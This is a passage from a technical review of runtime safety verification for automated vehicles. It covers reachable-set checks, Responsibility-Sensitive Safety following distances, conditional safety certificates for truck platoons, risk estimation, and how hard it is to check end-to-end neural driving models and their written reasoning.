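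The method would have prevented the crash in the pothole example. Suppose the vehicle accelerates from rest at 1.5 metres per second squared, reaches the oncoming lane after 3 metres, and occupies it from 2 to 4 seconds after starting. The oncoming car is 24 metres from the conflict point and travelling at 8 metres per second. If it can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, it could arrive after 2.3 seconds, while the vehicle is in the lane, so the complete turn fails the check. But for the first 1.5 seconds the vehicle can still stop short of the lane, assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared. It may therefore begin the turn if its plan includes a stop before the lane.

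After 1.5 seconds the car has slowed to 5 metres per second and is 14.25 metres away. It could still arrive in 2.0 seconds, but the automated vehicle would need 2.5 seconds to clear the lane. The new plan also fails the check, so the vehicle brakes. The driver was only slowing for the pothole, which the check did not need to determine, and now accelerates and passes in front of the vehicle.

Engineers would not have to repeat the proof after an update that changes how other drivers respond to the vehicle, because the range of lawful motions stays the same.

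The guarantee covers only legal safety, meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident provided that others obey the traffic rules (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*). Pek and Althoff can widen the region for a road user who is already misbehaving, but a driver who runs a red light without warning can still hit the vehicle. They consider it an advantage that one could then prove somebody else broke the rules, which helps to settle liability but does not protect the passengers.

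Computing every state from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely would take too long, so Pek and Althoff use only the states in which it has enough room either to brake behind the car ahead or to swerve into the next lane. At 13 metres per second and with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle needs about 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but about 16 metres to move 3.5 metres sideways at 8 metres per second squared. The regions for other road users are too large and the set of safe states is too small, so both approximations make the vehicle more cautious than necessary and never make it less cautious than it needs to be.

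### Test drives with a malicious planner

In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) reports 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series, conducted over two days in August 2018 on a fenced test site, in weather from heavy rain to sunshine. The stationary obstacles were foam dummies, which the car detected with its own sensors. For safety reasons, Pek simulated all moving cars and pedestrians and added them to the car's model.

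In some of these tests, the main planner was deliberately made to drive dangerously, choosing random speeds, weaving from side to side, and ignoring obstacles. In one run, it accelerated the car to about 10 metres per second towards a foam car. The check allowed the first 7 seconds of this plan, then made the car brake to a stop directly in front of the foam car. In another run, at 13 metres per second, the fallback swerved into the left lane. When a simulated car cut in and braked hard, the fallback braked in a test where the shoulder was off limits and swerved onto the shoulder in a second test where this was allowed.

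These tests support the claim that the check doesn't depend on the planner. By themselves, they are weak evidence of how often the check fails, because 127 tests without a failure would show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 2.4% in tests of this kind. They mainly show that the software and the car do what the proof describes. The moving road users were simulated, so the tests couldn't show whether real people stay within the predicted regions.

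Pek and colleagues also applied the method to critical city scenes recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that did not take other traffic into account.

The vehicle has to check each plan before it produces the next. Pek and Althoff criticise earlier methods as too slow for planners that produce 20 or more plans a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds per plan. They save time by planning the fallback's motion along the lane first, then its motion across the lane. Each step is a convex optimisation problem, which a solver can handle quickly because any locally best solution is also the best overall. But this split can produce trajectories the car can't drive when it has to brake and steer hard at once, so they limit the fallback to simple manoeuvres.

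A decision takes longer to check at a crowded junction than at an empty one. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore start with a coarse calculation that gives a quick but very cautious answer, and refine it while time remains.

### Computing times on a model racing car

Musau and colleagues measured computing times and collisions on a one-tenth-scale racing car and in a simulation of it. Their check computes where the car could be over the next second if it kept to the proposed command, using a chain of boxes that always contains the true reachable set. If a box touches an obstacle, the software halves the time step and repeats the check with more, tighter boxes, as long as time allows. Control returns to the main controller only after 1.5 seconds of safe proposals.

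The check assumes that other cars hold their speed and direction for that second, apart from a small uncertainty. This covers far fewer of their possible movements than Pek and Althoff's regions do, so it is easier to calculate but gives weaker protection.

The researchers tested three main controllers in simulation, at three speeds, with two or three cars on the track, and with and without obstacles. One controller steered towards the widest gap, one followed a fixed path, and one was a neural network that steered from camera images. They ran each combination five times, for one minute each. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

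| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no check | Runs with a collision, Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

Simplex reduced the total from 81 collisions in 180 runs to 22. Musau and colleagues claim an improvement for all three controllers, but by their own figures the gap-seeking one collided more often with Simplex than without it. All ten of its collisions with Simplex happened at the lowest speed with two cars on the track, where it had none without the check. They don't explain this. Their fallback was a slower version of the same gap-seeking controller, which they had not verified, so the guarantee covered the boxes but not what happened after the switch.

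Each check was allotted 25 milliseconds. The calculation took about 15 milliseconds on average on a laptop and about 10 on the model car's small computer, but in one set of runs on the car, the longest calculation averaged 31.6 milliseconds. Checks missed their deadline less than 3% of the time on the laptop and less than 2% on the car. The researchers used an ordinary operating system, and one built for strict deadlines should do better. A real vehicle would still need a rule for late results, and keeping the last verified plan, as Pek and Althoff do, would work here too.

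### The safe following distance

Reachable sets must be recomputed for every scene, but for common situations engineers can derive a formula once and use it as the check. The most widely discussed example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including "Right-of-way is given, not taken" and a duty to be careful where visibility is limited.

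The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. Suppose the car ahead, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at a_lead. It stops after

v_f² / (2a_lead)

metres. The vehicle behind is travelling at v_r and takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at a_acc during that time and so covers v_r ρ + ½a_acc ρ² metres. Its speed is then v_r + ρa_acc, and if it brakes at a_own from there on, it needs another (v_r + ρa_acc)² / (2a_own) metres to stop. The safe gap is the difference between the two cars' total distances:

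d = v_r ρ + ½a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρa_acc)² / (2a_own) − v_f² / (2a_lead)

or zero if this is negative. It is enough to compare the stopping points because the model has the lead car braking harder than the vehicle. Once the two speeds are equal, the gap only shrinks until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

In this example, an automated vehicle follows a lead car, and both are travelling at 20 metres per second. If the automated vehicle accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4, it covers 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 metres before it stops. A lead car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 40.4 metres. If the lead car can brake at 10, it stops in 20 metres, and the safe gap is 45.4 metres.

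The guarantee depends on an assumption about another driver's brakes, which the vehicle can't measure. Suppose the vehicle keeps a gap of 40.4 metres and the lead car brakes at 10 metres per second squared. If the vehicle held its speed while responding, it would stop 0.4 metres short of the lead car. If it accelerated, as the rule permits, it would hit the lead car at about 6.3 metres per second. Assuming that the lead car could stop instantly would remove this risk but require a gap of 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think such distances would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values that the rule uses.

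When the gap becomes too small, the vehicle must respond within ρ seconds and then brake at a_own or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. An inductive proof shows that a vehicle that always does this never hits the car ahead, as long as that car brakes no harder than assumed and doesn't reverse. The vehicle can also calculate a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and obey the strictest, so it doesn't have to check the 59,049 joint futures that ten road users can produce.

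Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other people following common-sense rules, and that it lacks a formal specification against which to verify a trajectory. The first objection applies partly to their own method, which relies on people following the law. Their formula for the following distance is nearly the same as the RSS formula, but it leaves out the following car's acceleration during the response time. For the two cars above, with the lead car braking at 8 m/s², their formula gives 35 metres and RSS gives 40.4. Each distance is provably safe under its own assumptions, but the proofs don't show which assumptions suit a particular road.

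### Traffic rules and missions

An automated vehicle has to obey traffic law as well as avoid collisions. REDriver, by Sun and colleagues, enforces traffic law on planned trajectories. Engineers write each rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over a period of time, and the software scores how far the plan is from breaking the rule. If the limit is 13.9 metres per second and the plan reaches a top speed of 13.0, the score is 0.9. A negative score means the plan breaks the rule.

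When a score falls too low, REDriver calculates which changes to the trajectory would raise it fastest and adjusts the plan. If the vehicle is going slightly too fast, it slows down a little instead of making an emergency stop. Sun and colleagues tested REDriver on two versions of the autopilot Apollo with a set of violations of Chinese traffic law. They found that Apollo obeyed the rules significantly more often and that REDriver added little computing time. A higher score does not prove that a plan is safe, however, so a vehicle would still need to check the adjusted plan for collisions.

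A plan can be safe and legal but still prevent the vehicle from completing its journey. For example, a vehicle might stay in its lane because there is little room to change, and so miss the last exit it could reach on its remaining charge. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a check for such cases. The mission consists of checkpoints the vehicle must visit, a goal, areas it must avoid and a fuel budget. Before the vehicle carries out each command, the software predicts several steps ahead. If any step would be unsafe or would make the mission impossible to complete, the software replaces the command with a fallback that follows the lane and slows down.

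Tsai and Hariri injected faults, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a forbidden area, into a planner's commands in a simple motorway simulator. Over 108 runs per method, the faulty planner completed 44% of its missions both without a check and with a Simplex check that covered only driving safety, compared with 73% with the mission check. When a pretrained neural network gave the commands, the mission check raised the success rate from 28% to 75%, though with only 36 runs per method.

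The safety-only checks were bound to miss the mission faults because they had no information about checkpoints or budgets. A check that had this information but tested only the current state is a more useful comparison. It detected faults in 41% of runs, but success stayed at 44% because it often detected them too late to save the mission. Looking ahead raised success to 52% with a horizon of one step and 72% with four, and longer horizons added almost nothing.

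In runs without faults, the mission check wrongly rejected 1% of feasible commands with a one-step horizon, 11% with six steps and 2% with eight. This uneven pattern is probably due to chance, since the paper's averages are consistent with only six runs per setting.

### Too much caution

A check that allows for everything a driver might lawfully do can keep the vehicle from ever going. Suppose the oncoming driver in the left turn really is giving way, and stops 8 metres from the conflict point. The vehicle is standing at the edge of the lane and needs 3.5 seconds to cross it. If the driver set off at 2 metres per second squared, the car would arrive in 2.8 seconds. The check therefore rejects the turn for as long as the driver waits, which produces the kind of standoff Broaddus and colleagues describe.

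In Musau and colleagues' simulation, the neural network controlled the car less often when the check allowed for more uncertainty about the car's physical properties. With a realistic estimate of the car's position, the network was in control 77% of the time when the check treated those properties as exactly known, 52% when it allowed for errors of 25%, and less than 2% when it allowed for errors of 45%. Lengthening the horizon eliminated the remaining collisions in later runs, but the fallback then drove much more often.

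Pek and Althoff reply that their method allows the safe first part of a plan even if the last seconds are unsafe. It intervenes as late as possible, and by then the other driver's actions have usually made clear whether it needs to intervene. Pek reports that the method did not make the car overly cautious in recordings of real traffic. This is good evidence for following and merging, where the other cars keep moving, but weaker evidence for standoffs, because recorded drivers only repeat what they did and never wait for the vehicle.

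Engineers can also narrow what the check assumes other drivers might do. If it assumes that a stopped driver needs at least a second to set off, the oncoming car can't arrive for 3.8 seconds, and the check approves the turn. But that approval depends on another assumption about a stranger, which could be wrong if the driver's foot is already on the accelerator.

### A fallback that is itself dangerous

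A vehicle that stops to avoid a hazard ahead may be hit from behind. Suppose the vehicle and the car following it are both travelling at 20 metres per second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared, that driver needs a gap of about 13.5 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 8, the driver needs about 38 metres, which is more than many people leave. A fallback that brakes gently has to start earlier, so it interrupts more journeys.

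Pek and Althoff exclude cars behind the vehicle in its own lane from the calculation, because the law requires those cars to keep their distance, but include them when the vehicle changes lanes. They also penalise hard braking, so the fallback brakes gently where it can, and the vehicle can return to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes. This makes a rear-end collision less likely, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

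Stopping may also be unsafe in some places, such as on a level crossing or just beyond a bend on a fast road. Pek and Althoff's definition allows for this, since it can require the fallback to end in designated areas. But somebody has to designate those areas, and on a long bridge without a shoulder there may be none within reach.

Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed missions of a system with a weaker fallback. The fallback had taken over in all of them without rescuing the mission. In 24 of the 30, the failure was one of basic driving safety, and 21 occurred in dense traffic. They conclude that their system needs better recovery more than better detection. Besides validating the check, engineers therefore have to show that, from every state in which it can take over, the fallback brings the vehicle to a place where it can safely remain.

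### The same faulty picture of the street

The check may also use the same faulty model as the planner. Pek and Althoff's proof assumes that the vehicle detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, so its guarantee doesn't apply if the perception software misses a cyclist in plain sight. The check then computes no region for that cyclist and can approve a plan that hits them.

Fictitious road users placed at the edge of the visible area, as in Bozga and Sifakis's design, can represent people hidden from the sensors. They don't help if the software fails to recognise a cyclist who is in the sensors' view, because the model shows that part of the road as visible and empty.

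Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose sensing every object with at least two independent systems. They aim for 10^−9 deaths per hour of driving and say that about 10^5 hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensing. This is plausible because, by the zero-failure formula, a system that runs for 10^5 hours without a dangerous error has an error rate below 3 × 10^−5 per hour at 95% confidence. If two such systems are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is below 9 × 10^−10.

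But the two systems can fail from a shared cause, just as a camera and a lidar can. If a shared cause is behind only one in a thousand of the first system's errors, the rate of joint failures could be as high as 3 × 10^−8, thirty times the target. Testers would again need around 10^9 hours to rule that out by counting joint failures.

The check could also bypass the trained detectors and count a place as occupied if anything above the road surface there reflects laser light. This would catch some of the cyclists the planner's software misses, but the vehicle would also brake for steam and drifting plastic bags, and each needless stop risks a rear-end collision.

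## Safety arguments completed while driving, and between vehicles

Proofs made before release depend on conditions, some of which can be checked on the road. Deciding whether a vehicle may carry passengers requires a single argument that combines the proofs with these checks. Engineers call this argument and its evidence a safety case. They normally finish it before release, but they can leave some steps for the vehicle to complete on the road with its own measurements.

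### Rushby's run-time certification

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, developed this idea, mostly for aircraft. He defines certification as a judgement that using a given system in a given context will not pose unacceptable risks. Traditionally, developers follow the steps in a standard and hand over the prescribed evidence, often without spelling out what it is supposed to prove. Rushby would have them write out the claims, the evidence and the argument, and suggests theorems of the form

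A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

S is the design, R is the safety claim, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from everything to its left.

For the left turn, R could be that the vehicle never occupies the oncoming lane when another car could reach it, and S could be the check that approves or rejects plans. The assumptions might be that the vehicle can brake at 4 metres per second squared, that no oncoming car accelerates at more than 2, and that the software detects everyone in view. Before release, engineers prove the theorem and gather evidence for each assumption. On the road, monitors check assumptions against whatever the vehicle can measure, such as its own braking and the acceleration of the cars it tracks. The certifier accepts the proof, the monitors and the planned response to an alarm without seeing any of the models the vehicle will build.

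Rushby would still certify systems before release. He would use run-time methods mainly for circumstances the developers did not anticipate, because he assumes that certified systems seldom have accidents in circumstances their developers anticipated. That assumption is reasonable for airliners but weaker for automated vehicles, which have a much shorter record.

Some assumptions cannot be monitored. In 2005, near Perth in Australia, the unit that supplies a Boeing 777 with air and motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty, and the autopilot responded to essentially random inputs. A monitor for that assumption would have had to identify the faulty sensors, which is the difficult part. The assumption that the software detects every cyclist in view has the same problem. Rushby instead proposes recording how the software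 behaves during testing and raising an alarm when it behaves differently, although an alarm may only mean that nobody tested the current situation.

Rushby and Shankar, in *Assurance for Complex Systems*, advise engineers to monitor the claims in the safety case rather than the software's own requirements, because certified software nearly always meets its requirements and the mistakes are in the requirements themselves. In another incident from 2005, for example, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps. The one that rated itself healthier was in charge but could no longer send commands, and the backup did not start because that required both computers to report a failure. A monitor could have caught this by checking a simple system-level rule, such as that the pumps must run at least once an hour.

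The response to an alarm can also cause harm. In 1997, the display system of an Airbus A300 treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover. A certifier therefore needs evidence about both the monitor and the response to its alarms.

### Conditional safety certificates

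Rushby's theorem covers one system whose developers know its parts. When vehicles from different manufacturers cooperate, the safety of each may depend on the brakes or software of the other, and no single company is responsible for the combination. Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates for this case. The method works as follows:

1. Before release, each manufacturer's engineers list the safety guarantees that their vehicle can give and the demands that other systems must meet for each guarantee to hold.
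2. An independent assessor examines the argument for each guarantee and certifies it together with its demands.
3. The manufacturer stores the certificate in the vehicle as a set of logical formulas, which combine the demands with "and" and "or".
4. When two vehicles meet, their software compares the demands of one with the guarantees of the other. It also tests conditions that depend on the pair, such as how long messages take to arrive.
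5. Each vehicle uses the best guarantee whose conditions hold, and evaluates the formulas again whenever a condition changes.

People do the difficult reasoning before release, and the vehicles only have to evaluate a few logical formulas. This also saves assessors work, because 20 truck models can form 400 combinations of a leading and a following model but need only 20 certificates. Farm machinery raises the same problem, because a baler from one manufacturer can steer and accelerate a tractor from another.

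Manufacturers have to agree on what the guarantees mean. Braking at 5 metres per second squared could refer to an empty truck on a dry road or a full one in the rain, so two certificates based on different definitions could appear compatible but fail in practice. The certificate also has to be updated as the vehicle's condition changes. Cheng and colleagues call the link between a stored model and the running system a causal connection. Without one, a truck's certificate would still guarantee full braking after its brakes had overheated.

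### Two trucks in a platoon

In a platoon, trucks drive close together to save fuel, and each follower brakes automatically when the truck ahead does. Suppose two trucks travel at 22 metres per second, or about 80 kilometres per hour. The leading truck's certificate guarantees that the truck will not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared and will announce any braking by radio. If the message arrives in time, the following truck starts to brake 0.2 seconds after the leader. Otherwise, it relies on its radar and starts to brake after 0.6 seconds. These figures are illustrative.

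The required gap is

d = vρ + v² / (2b) − v² / (2a)

where v is the speed of both trucks, ρ is the follower's response time, b is the braking that the follower can guarantee, and a is the hardest braking by the leader. This is the following-distance formula from the previous section, without any acceleration during the response time. The follower's certificate contains four versions of the guarantee, each with its own conditions.

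| Follower's guaranteed braking | Braking messages arrive in time | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | Yes | 4.4 m |
| 5 m/s² | No | 13.2 m |
| 4 m/s² | Yes | 16.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | No | 25.3 m |

The trucks start with the first version and a gap of 4.4 metres. On a long descent, a monitor in the follower detects hot brakes, so that truck can now guarantee braking of only 4 metres per second squared. The third version then applies, and the gap has to grow by 12.1 metres. Nobody needs to analyse the new situation on the road, because the engineers worked out the distance and the assessor approved it before release.

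But the follower needs about 8 seconds to open the gap if it drops back gently, never more than 2 metres per second slower than the leader. If the leader braked as hard as it is allowed to at the start of that period, the follower would hit it 2.3 seconds later at about 3 metres per second. The certificate covers the old gap with good brakes and the new gap with weak ones, but not the time in between.

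The leader can limit its braking to 4 metres per second squared until the gap has opened. Both trucks then brake equally hard, and by the formula 4.4 metres is enough again. However, the leader may need its full brakes during those 8 seconds, for instance because a car stops in front of it. Alternatively, the trucks can keep a larger gap from the start, which loses part of the fuel saving. Either way, the engineers have to analyse the transitions as well as the versions in the table.

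### Plans that vehicles exchange

The trucks choose from already approved versions of a guarantee, but vehicles that work out joint manoeuvres on the road may produce plans that no one has seen. In the talk slides *Complete Agent-driven Model-based Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) conclude that approving the vehicle type once is not enough for systems that develop and exchange plans while operating, and that these systems need validation and certification again at run time.

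Their own proposal addresses a different problem, the enormous number of tests that an autonomous system needs before release. It combines the module test suites described earlier with tests of complete journeys. In the accompanying paper, Eder and colleagues explain that module tests can't simply be strung together for this purpose. One of their freight train tests places the train close to its destination without its ever having approached, which is useful for testing the code but almost never happens on a track.

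Eder and colleagues arrange possible journeys in a tree, whose branches follow the laws of motion and end in sensible states, such as the train standing at its destination. Programs called test agents run many journeys at once, most in simulation and some on the real train. A coordinating agent tracks which parts of the controller's behaviour the tests have covered, and directs the tests still in progress to the parts not yet covered. They suggest that tests on the real train should cover every normal transition in the controller's model. To make rare events happen often enough, the testers corrupt the position readings.

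These agents organise tests before release and do not certify plans on the road. The paper explicitly excludes the assurance of systems whose plans change. The researchers illustrate the proposal with a model of the train controller, for which they generated module tests and drew part of a journey tree, but they leave detailed evaluation to future work. So they give no method or experiment to support their claim about run-time certification.

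The claim is still partly right. Suppose two cars on a motorway, one in the left lane and one in the right, both plan to move into the same gap in the middle lane. Each plan is safe if the other car stays in its lane, but together they cause a crash. No approval before release can cover that pair of plans, so the cars have to compare them on the road. But before release, people can approve the rule that the cars use to compare plans. For example, each plan could reserve stretches of road at certain times, and a plan would be valid only if its reservations did not overlap with any other car's. These reservations would be much like the stretches of road that Bozga and Sifakis's coordinator hands out.

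The rule also has to cover lost messages. If the first car sends a new plan and gets no reply, it can't determine whether the second has made room. It should keep its old plan, which must end in a safe place. Engineers validate such rules before release, and the vehicles then verify new plans on the road. People would have to do further validation only if the vehicles began to use a rule or a kind of manoeuvre that the original approval did not cover.

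### Estimating risk during the drive

A certificate is binary, but many conditions on the road worsen gradually. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps a running estimate of how often a vehicle would collide under the current conditions. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers draw before release. Threats, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, are on the left, the event in which control starts to be lost is in the middle, and the consequences are on the right. Between these stages are barriers that can stop the chain of events.

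Their example is a car in the Carla simulator. The threats are pedestrians (T₁) and other vehicles in the car's path (T₂), and the middle event is approaching an obstacle too fast. A neural network that steers the car from camera images is the first barrier against both threats (B₁ and B₂), and automatic emergency braking by radar is the second (B₃). If R stands for how often something happens per minute and P for the probability that a barrier works, then

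R(too fast) = R(T₁) × (1 − P(B₁)) + R(T₂) × (1 − P(B₂))

R(collision) = R(too fast) × (1 − P(B₃))

All of these values depend on the current state, which consists of known faults, the weather and the outputs of the monitors. In an invented example, the car meets 1.5 threats a minute, the network handles 90% of them, and emergency braking handles 80% of the rest. The estimated rate is 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03 collisions a minute. If a camera blurs and the network's success rate drops to 60%, the estimate rises to 0.12. If heavy rain also reduces the braking system's success rate to 60%, it rises to 0.24.

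Hartsell and colleagues estimated the network's success rate from 300 simulated scenes. For a condition such as a blurred camera, they counted the n scenes in which it was present and the k of those in which the car still approached too fast, and used

P(barrier works) = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

With 14 failures in 50 scenes, this gives 1 − 15/52, or about 0.71. They then combined the results for the separate conditions as though the conditions were independent, which requires much less data than testing every combination of blur, blocked lenses and unfamiliar images.

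The researchers tested the estimates against the collisions in 608 simulated runs. Collisions were more frequent where the estimate was higher, although the method overestimated the risk when it predicted more than one collision a minute. They also compared the method with a fixed rate for all runs, set to the true average of 0.829 collisions a minute. The changing estimate fitted the results better, with a log likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. The paper reports the difference of 30.9 as a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of one. On average, the changing estimate made the outcome of a run about 5% more probable than the fixed rate did. The gain per run is modest, but the comparison favoured the fixed rate, since nobody would know the true average in advance.

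On a desktop computer with four graphics cards, calculating the risk took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened each driving cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 13 metres per second, the car therefore travels 2.8 metres per cycle instead of 0.3. Most of the extra load came from a network that detects unfamiliar images. A vehicle could run that network less often than its controls, but the estimate would then be less current.

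Hartsell and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that follows a pipeline. When one of the robot's thrusters weakened, the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the robot redistributed the work among its thrusters. The researchers had not yet checked these estimates against a large number of runs.

In a safety case, the estimate can replace a fixed figure for the remaining risk. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, that part of the argument no longer holds and the vehicle must act, for example by stopping. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *TIGARS*, a project on the assurance of autonomous road vehicles, likewise recommend that a safety case address whether a system will remain trustworthy as its surroundings change. They also warn against assuming that failures are independent. ReSonAte makes this assumption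 for its barriers, accounting only for shared causes that a monitor measures, such as rain.

A larger obstacle is that a vehicle fit for public roads fails far too rarely for its barriers to be measured as easily as those of the simulated car, which crashed nearly once a minute. Even if a barrier worked in all 300 scenes, the formula would give a failure probability of 1/302, or about 0.3%, and the true value could be a thousand times lower. Hartsell and colleagues suggest searching deliberately for rare failures in future work. Until somebody does, the method is better suited to showing that conditions are getting worse than that the risk is acceptably low.

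### Road users without certificates

A certificate could resolve the standoff from the previous section, in which the vehicle never turns because the stopped oncoming car might start moving. If that car were also automated and its certificate guaranteed that it would remain stopped for five seconds after confirming by radio, the vehicle would have enough time to cross. A delivery van with its own sensors could also report that the cycle lane behind it was empty.

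Human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians carry no certificates. If a car with a human driver moves between the two trucks, the following truck gets no braking messages and has to allow for much harder braking. At 8 metres per second squared, the gap required by the formula is about 31 metres even with good brakes, seven times the gap in the platoon. Certificates would not help much even if most road users had them. If nine in ten did, all ten people at a busy junction would have one only about 35% of the time. The vehicle therefore needs a safe way to deal with people who have no certificate, and it can use certificates only to be less cautious towards those who do. Certificates are more promising for motorway platoons and fenced sites such as ports and mines, because operators can control who takes part.

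### False messages

A guarantee may also be false. The leading truck's sensors might be faulty, its software might have changed since the assessment, or somebody might be sending forged messages. A digital signature can show which vehicle sent a message but not whether the content is true. If the leader brakes at 7 metres per second squared instead of the guaranteed 5, a follower 4.4 metres behind with good brakes hits it after 1.7 seconds, at over 4 metres per second. The follower's radar can detect that the leader is braking harder than guaranteed, but only after the braking has started.

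Vehicles can check some claims earlier, for example by comparing the leader's reported braking with how hard it actually brakes on ordinary stretches of road. For the rest, engineers have to decide how much harm from one false message is acceptable and keep the gap between vehicles large enough to stay within that limit. In 2016, slides from *WP6* of the European research project EMC2 still listed security assurance for conditional certificates as under investigation.

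### Interactions nobody foresaw

Even a true guarantee covers only the interactions that its designers considered. Suppose eight trucks, each 16 metres long, drive 4.4 metres apart. Each pair meets its certificate, so no truck will hit the one ahead. But the trucks occupy almost 160 metres of road beside a motorway entrance, leaving no usable gap, and a car on the slip road may run out of space before it can join. If the certificates cover only rear-end collisions, the platoon violates none of them, and the vehicles' software would report no problem.

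In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) call failures of this kind systemic because they come from interactions between parts that may each work correctly. They also distinguish uncertainty that engineers can express in probabilities from complete ignorance of something relevant. They conclude that resolving such ignorance takes measures outside the system. In the platoon's case, somebody would have to notice cars stranded on the slip road and add a rule that trucks must open a gap near entrances.

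## When the model is hidden inside a neural network

Most of the checks described so far, including residual tests and reachable sets, start from a list of objects. Many newer driving systems don't produce such a list, or don't use it to drive. One network, or several trained together, turns sensor data into a path. Whatever the system represents about the traffic exists only as activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next.

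In the left-turn example, an engineer could check whether the run-time model gave a hidden cyclist a probability of 0.05. In a neural network, that possibility might be spread across thousands of activations or not be represented at all. The proofs also require the model's error to stay below e, but that condition has no meaning here because nobody has defined a distance between a street and a set of activations. Engineers can still test the builder before release and check the finished path on the road, but they can't inspect the model in between.

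### End-to-end networks

BridgeDrive, an end-to-end network published in 2026, uses a diffusion model to generate its trajectory from camera, lidar and radar data. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of simulated routes. One route in each pair is ordinary, and the other changes the appearance, the layout or how other road users behave. BridgeDrive succeeded on 95% of the ordinary routes and 75% of the altered ones.

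BridgeDrive outputs detected objects and a top-down map. In networks like it, such outputs usually serve as extra training tasks, and the path doesn't have to depend on them. The object list could be completely accurate even if the network computes the path from other information in its activations. To learn whether a listed cyclist affects the path, engineers have to change the input or the activations and see whether the path changes.

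### Predicted video

A learned world model predicts how the scene will develop. In the design that Feng, Wang and Yang (2025), in *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving*, describe, one part of the network compresses the sensor data into a latent state, a compact set of numbers. Another part predicts the next latent state from the current one and a possible action, and by repeating this step the vehicle can compare several actions before taking one. The survey writes the prediction as

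z(T+1), τ(T+1) = w(I(T), …, I(T−t), P(T), …, P(T−t))

where I and P are recent camera images and lidar points, z is the predicted scene and τ is the vehicle's own path.

MILE, one of the eight autopilots that Li and colleagues tested, is a world model that outputs predicted images and top-down maps along with driving actions. Later models such as GAIA-2 (2025) generate video of what would follow from a chosen action.

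A single predicted video can't replace the missing object list, because it shows only one possible future. If the latent state gives the hidden cyclist a probability of 0.05, about one generated video in twenty should show somebody riding out from behind the van. The software would have to generate 59 videos to have a 95% chance that at least one shows the cyclist, and would then need a detector to find the cyclist.

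Comparing the predicted video with what the cameras record a moment later doesn't help much either. A cyclist 40 pixels wide and 80 high fills about 0.15% of a high-definition image, so a prediction that omits the cyclist can still have a very low average error. World models that predict which parts of the space around the vehicle will be occupied are easier to check. Engineers can compare the prediction for each part with later laser returns, and a trusted check can keep the vehicle out of the parts predicted to be occupied.

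### Written reasoning

A vision-language-action model turns images and text into driving actions, and many such models also output reasons as text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, released in 2026, has about 10 billion parameters. It takes images from four cameras, the vehicle's recent movement and a text prompt as input. It generates a sentence of reasoning, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side", and then a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Researchers can run it in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, in scenes reconstructed from real drives.

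A sentence like this can't replace an object list, because it contains no distances or speeds from which to compute a reachable set and leaves out every road user except the truck. It could still be useful as a record of why the vehicle chose its path, if the path depends on it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some designs the path doesn't depend on the text, because the network produces the two separately from the same visual features. One reason for this design is that writing out the reasoning first takes too long.

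Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its path. In the strictest sense of faithfulness, the images influence the path only through the text:

p(path | text, images) = p(path | text)

Alpamayo is designed to compute the path from the images as well as the text. Computing it from the text alone would be dangerous in a vehicle, because a planner that received only a sentence about a truck could not avoid a cyclist next to the truck.

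Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The later version often predicted better paths even where an annotator judged its reasoning to be equal or worse, so better driving is not evidence of better reasoning.

### Whether the path matches the text

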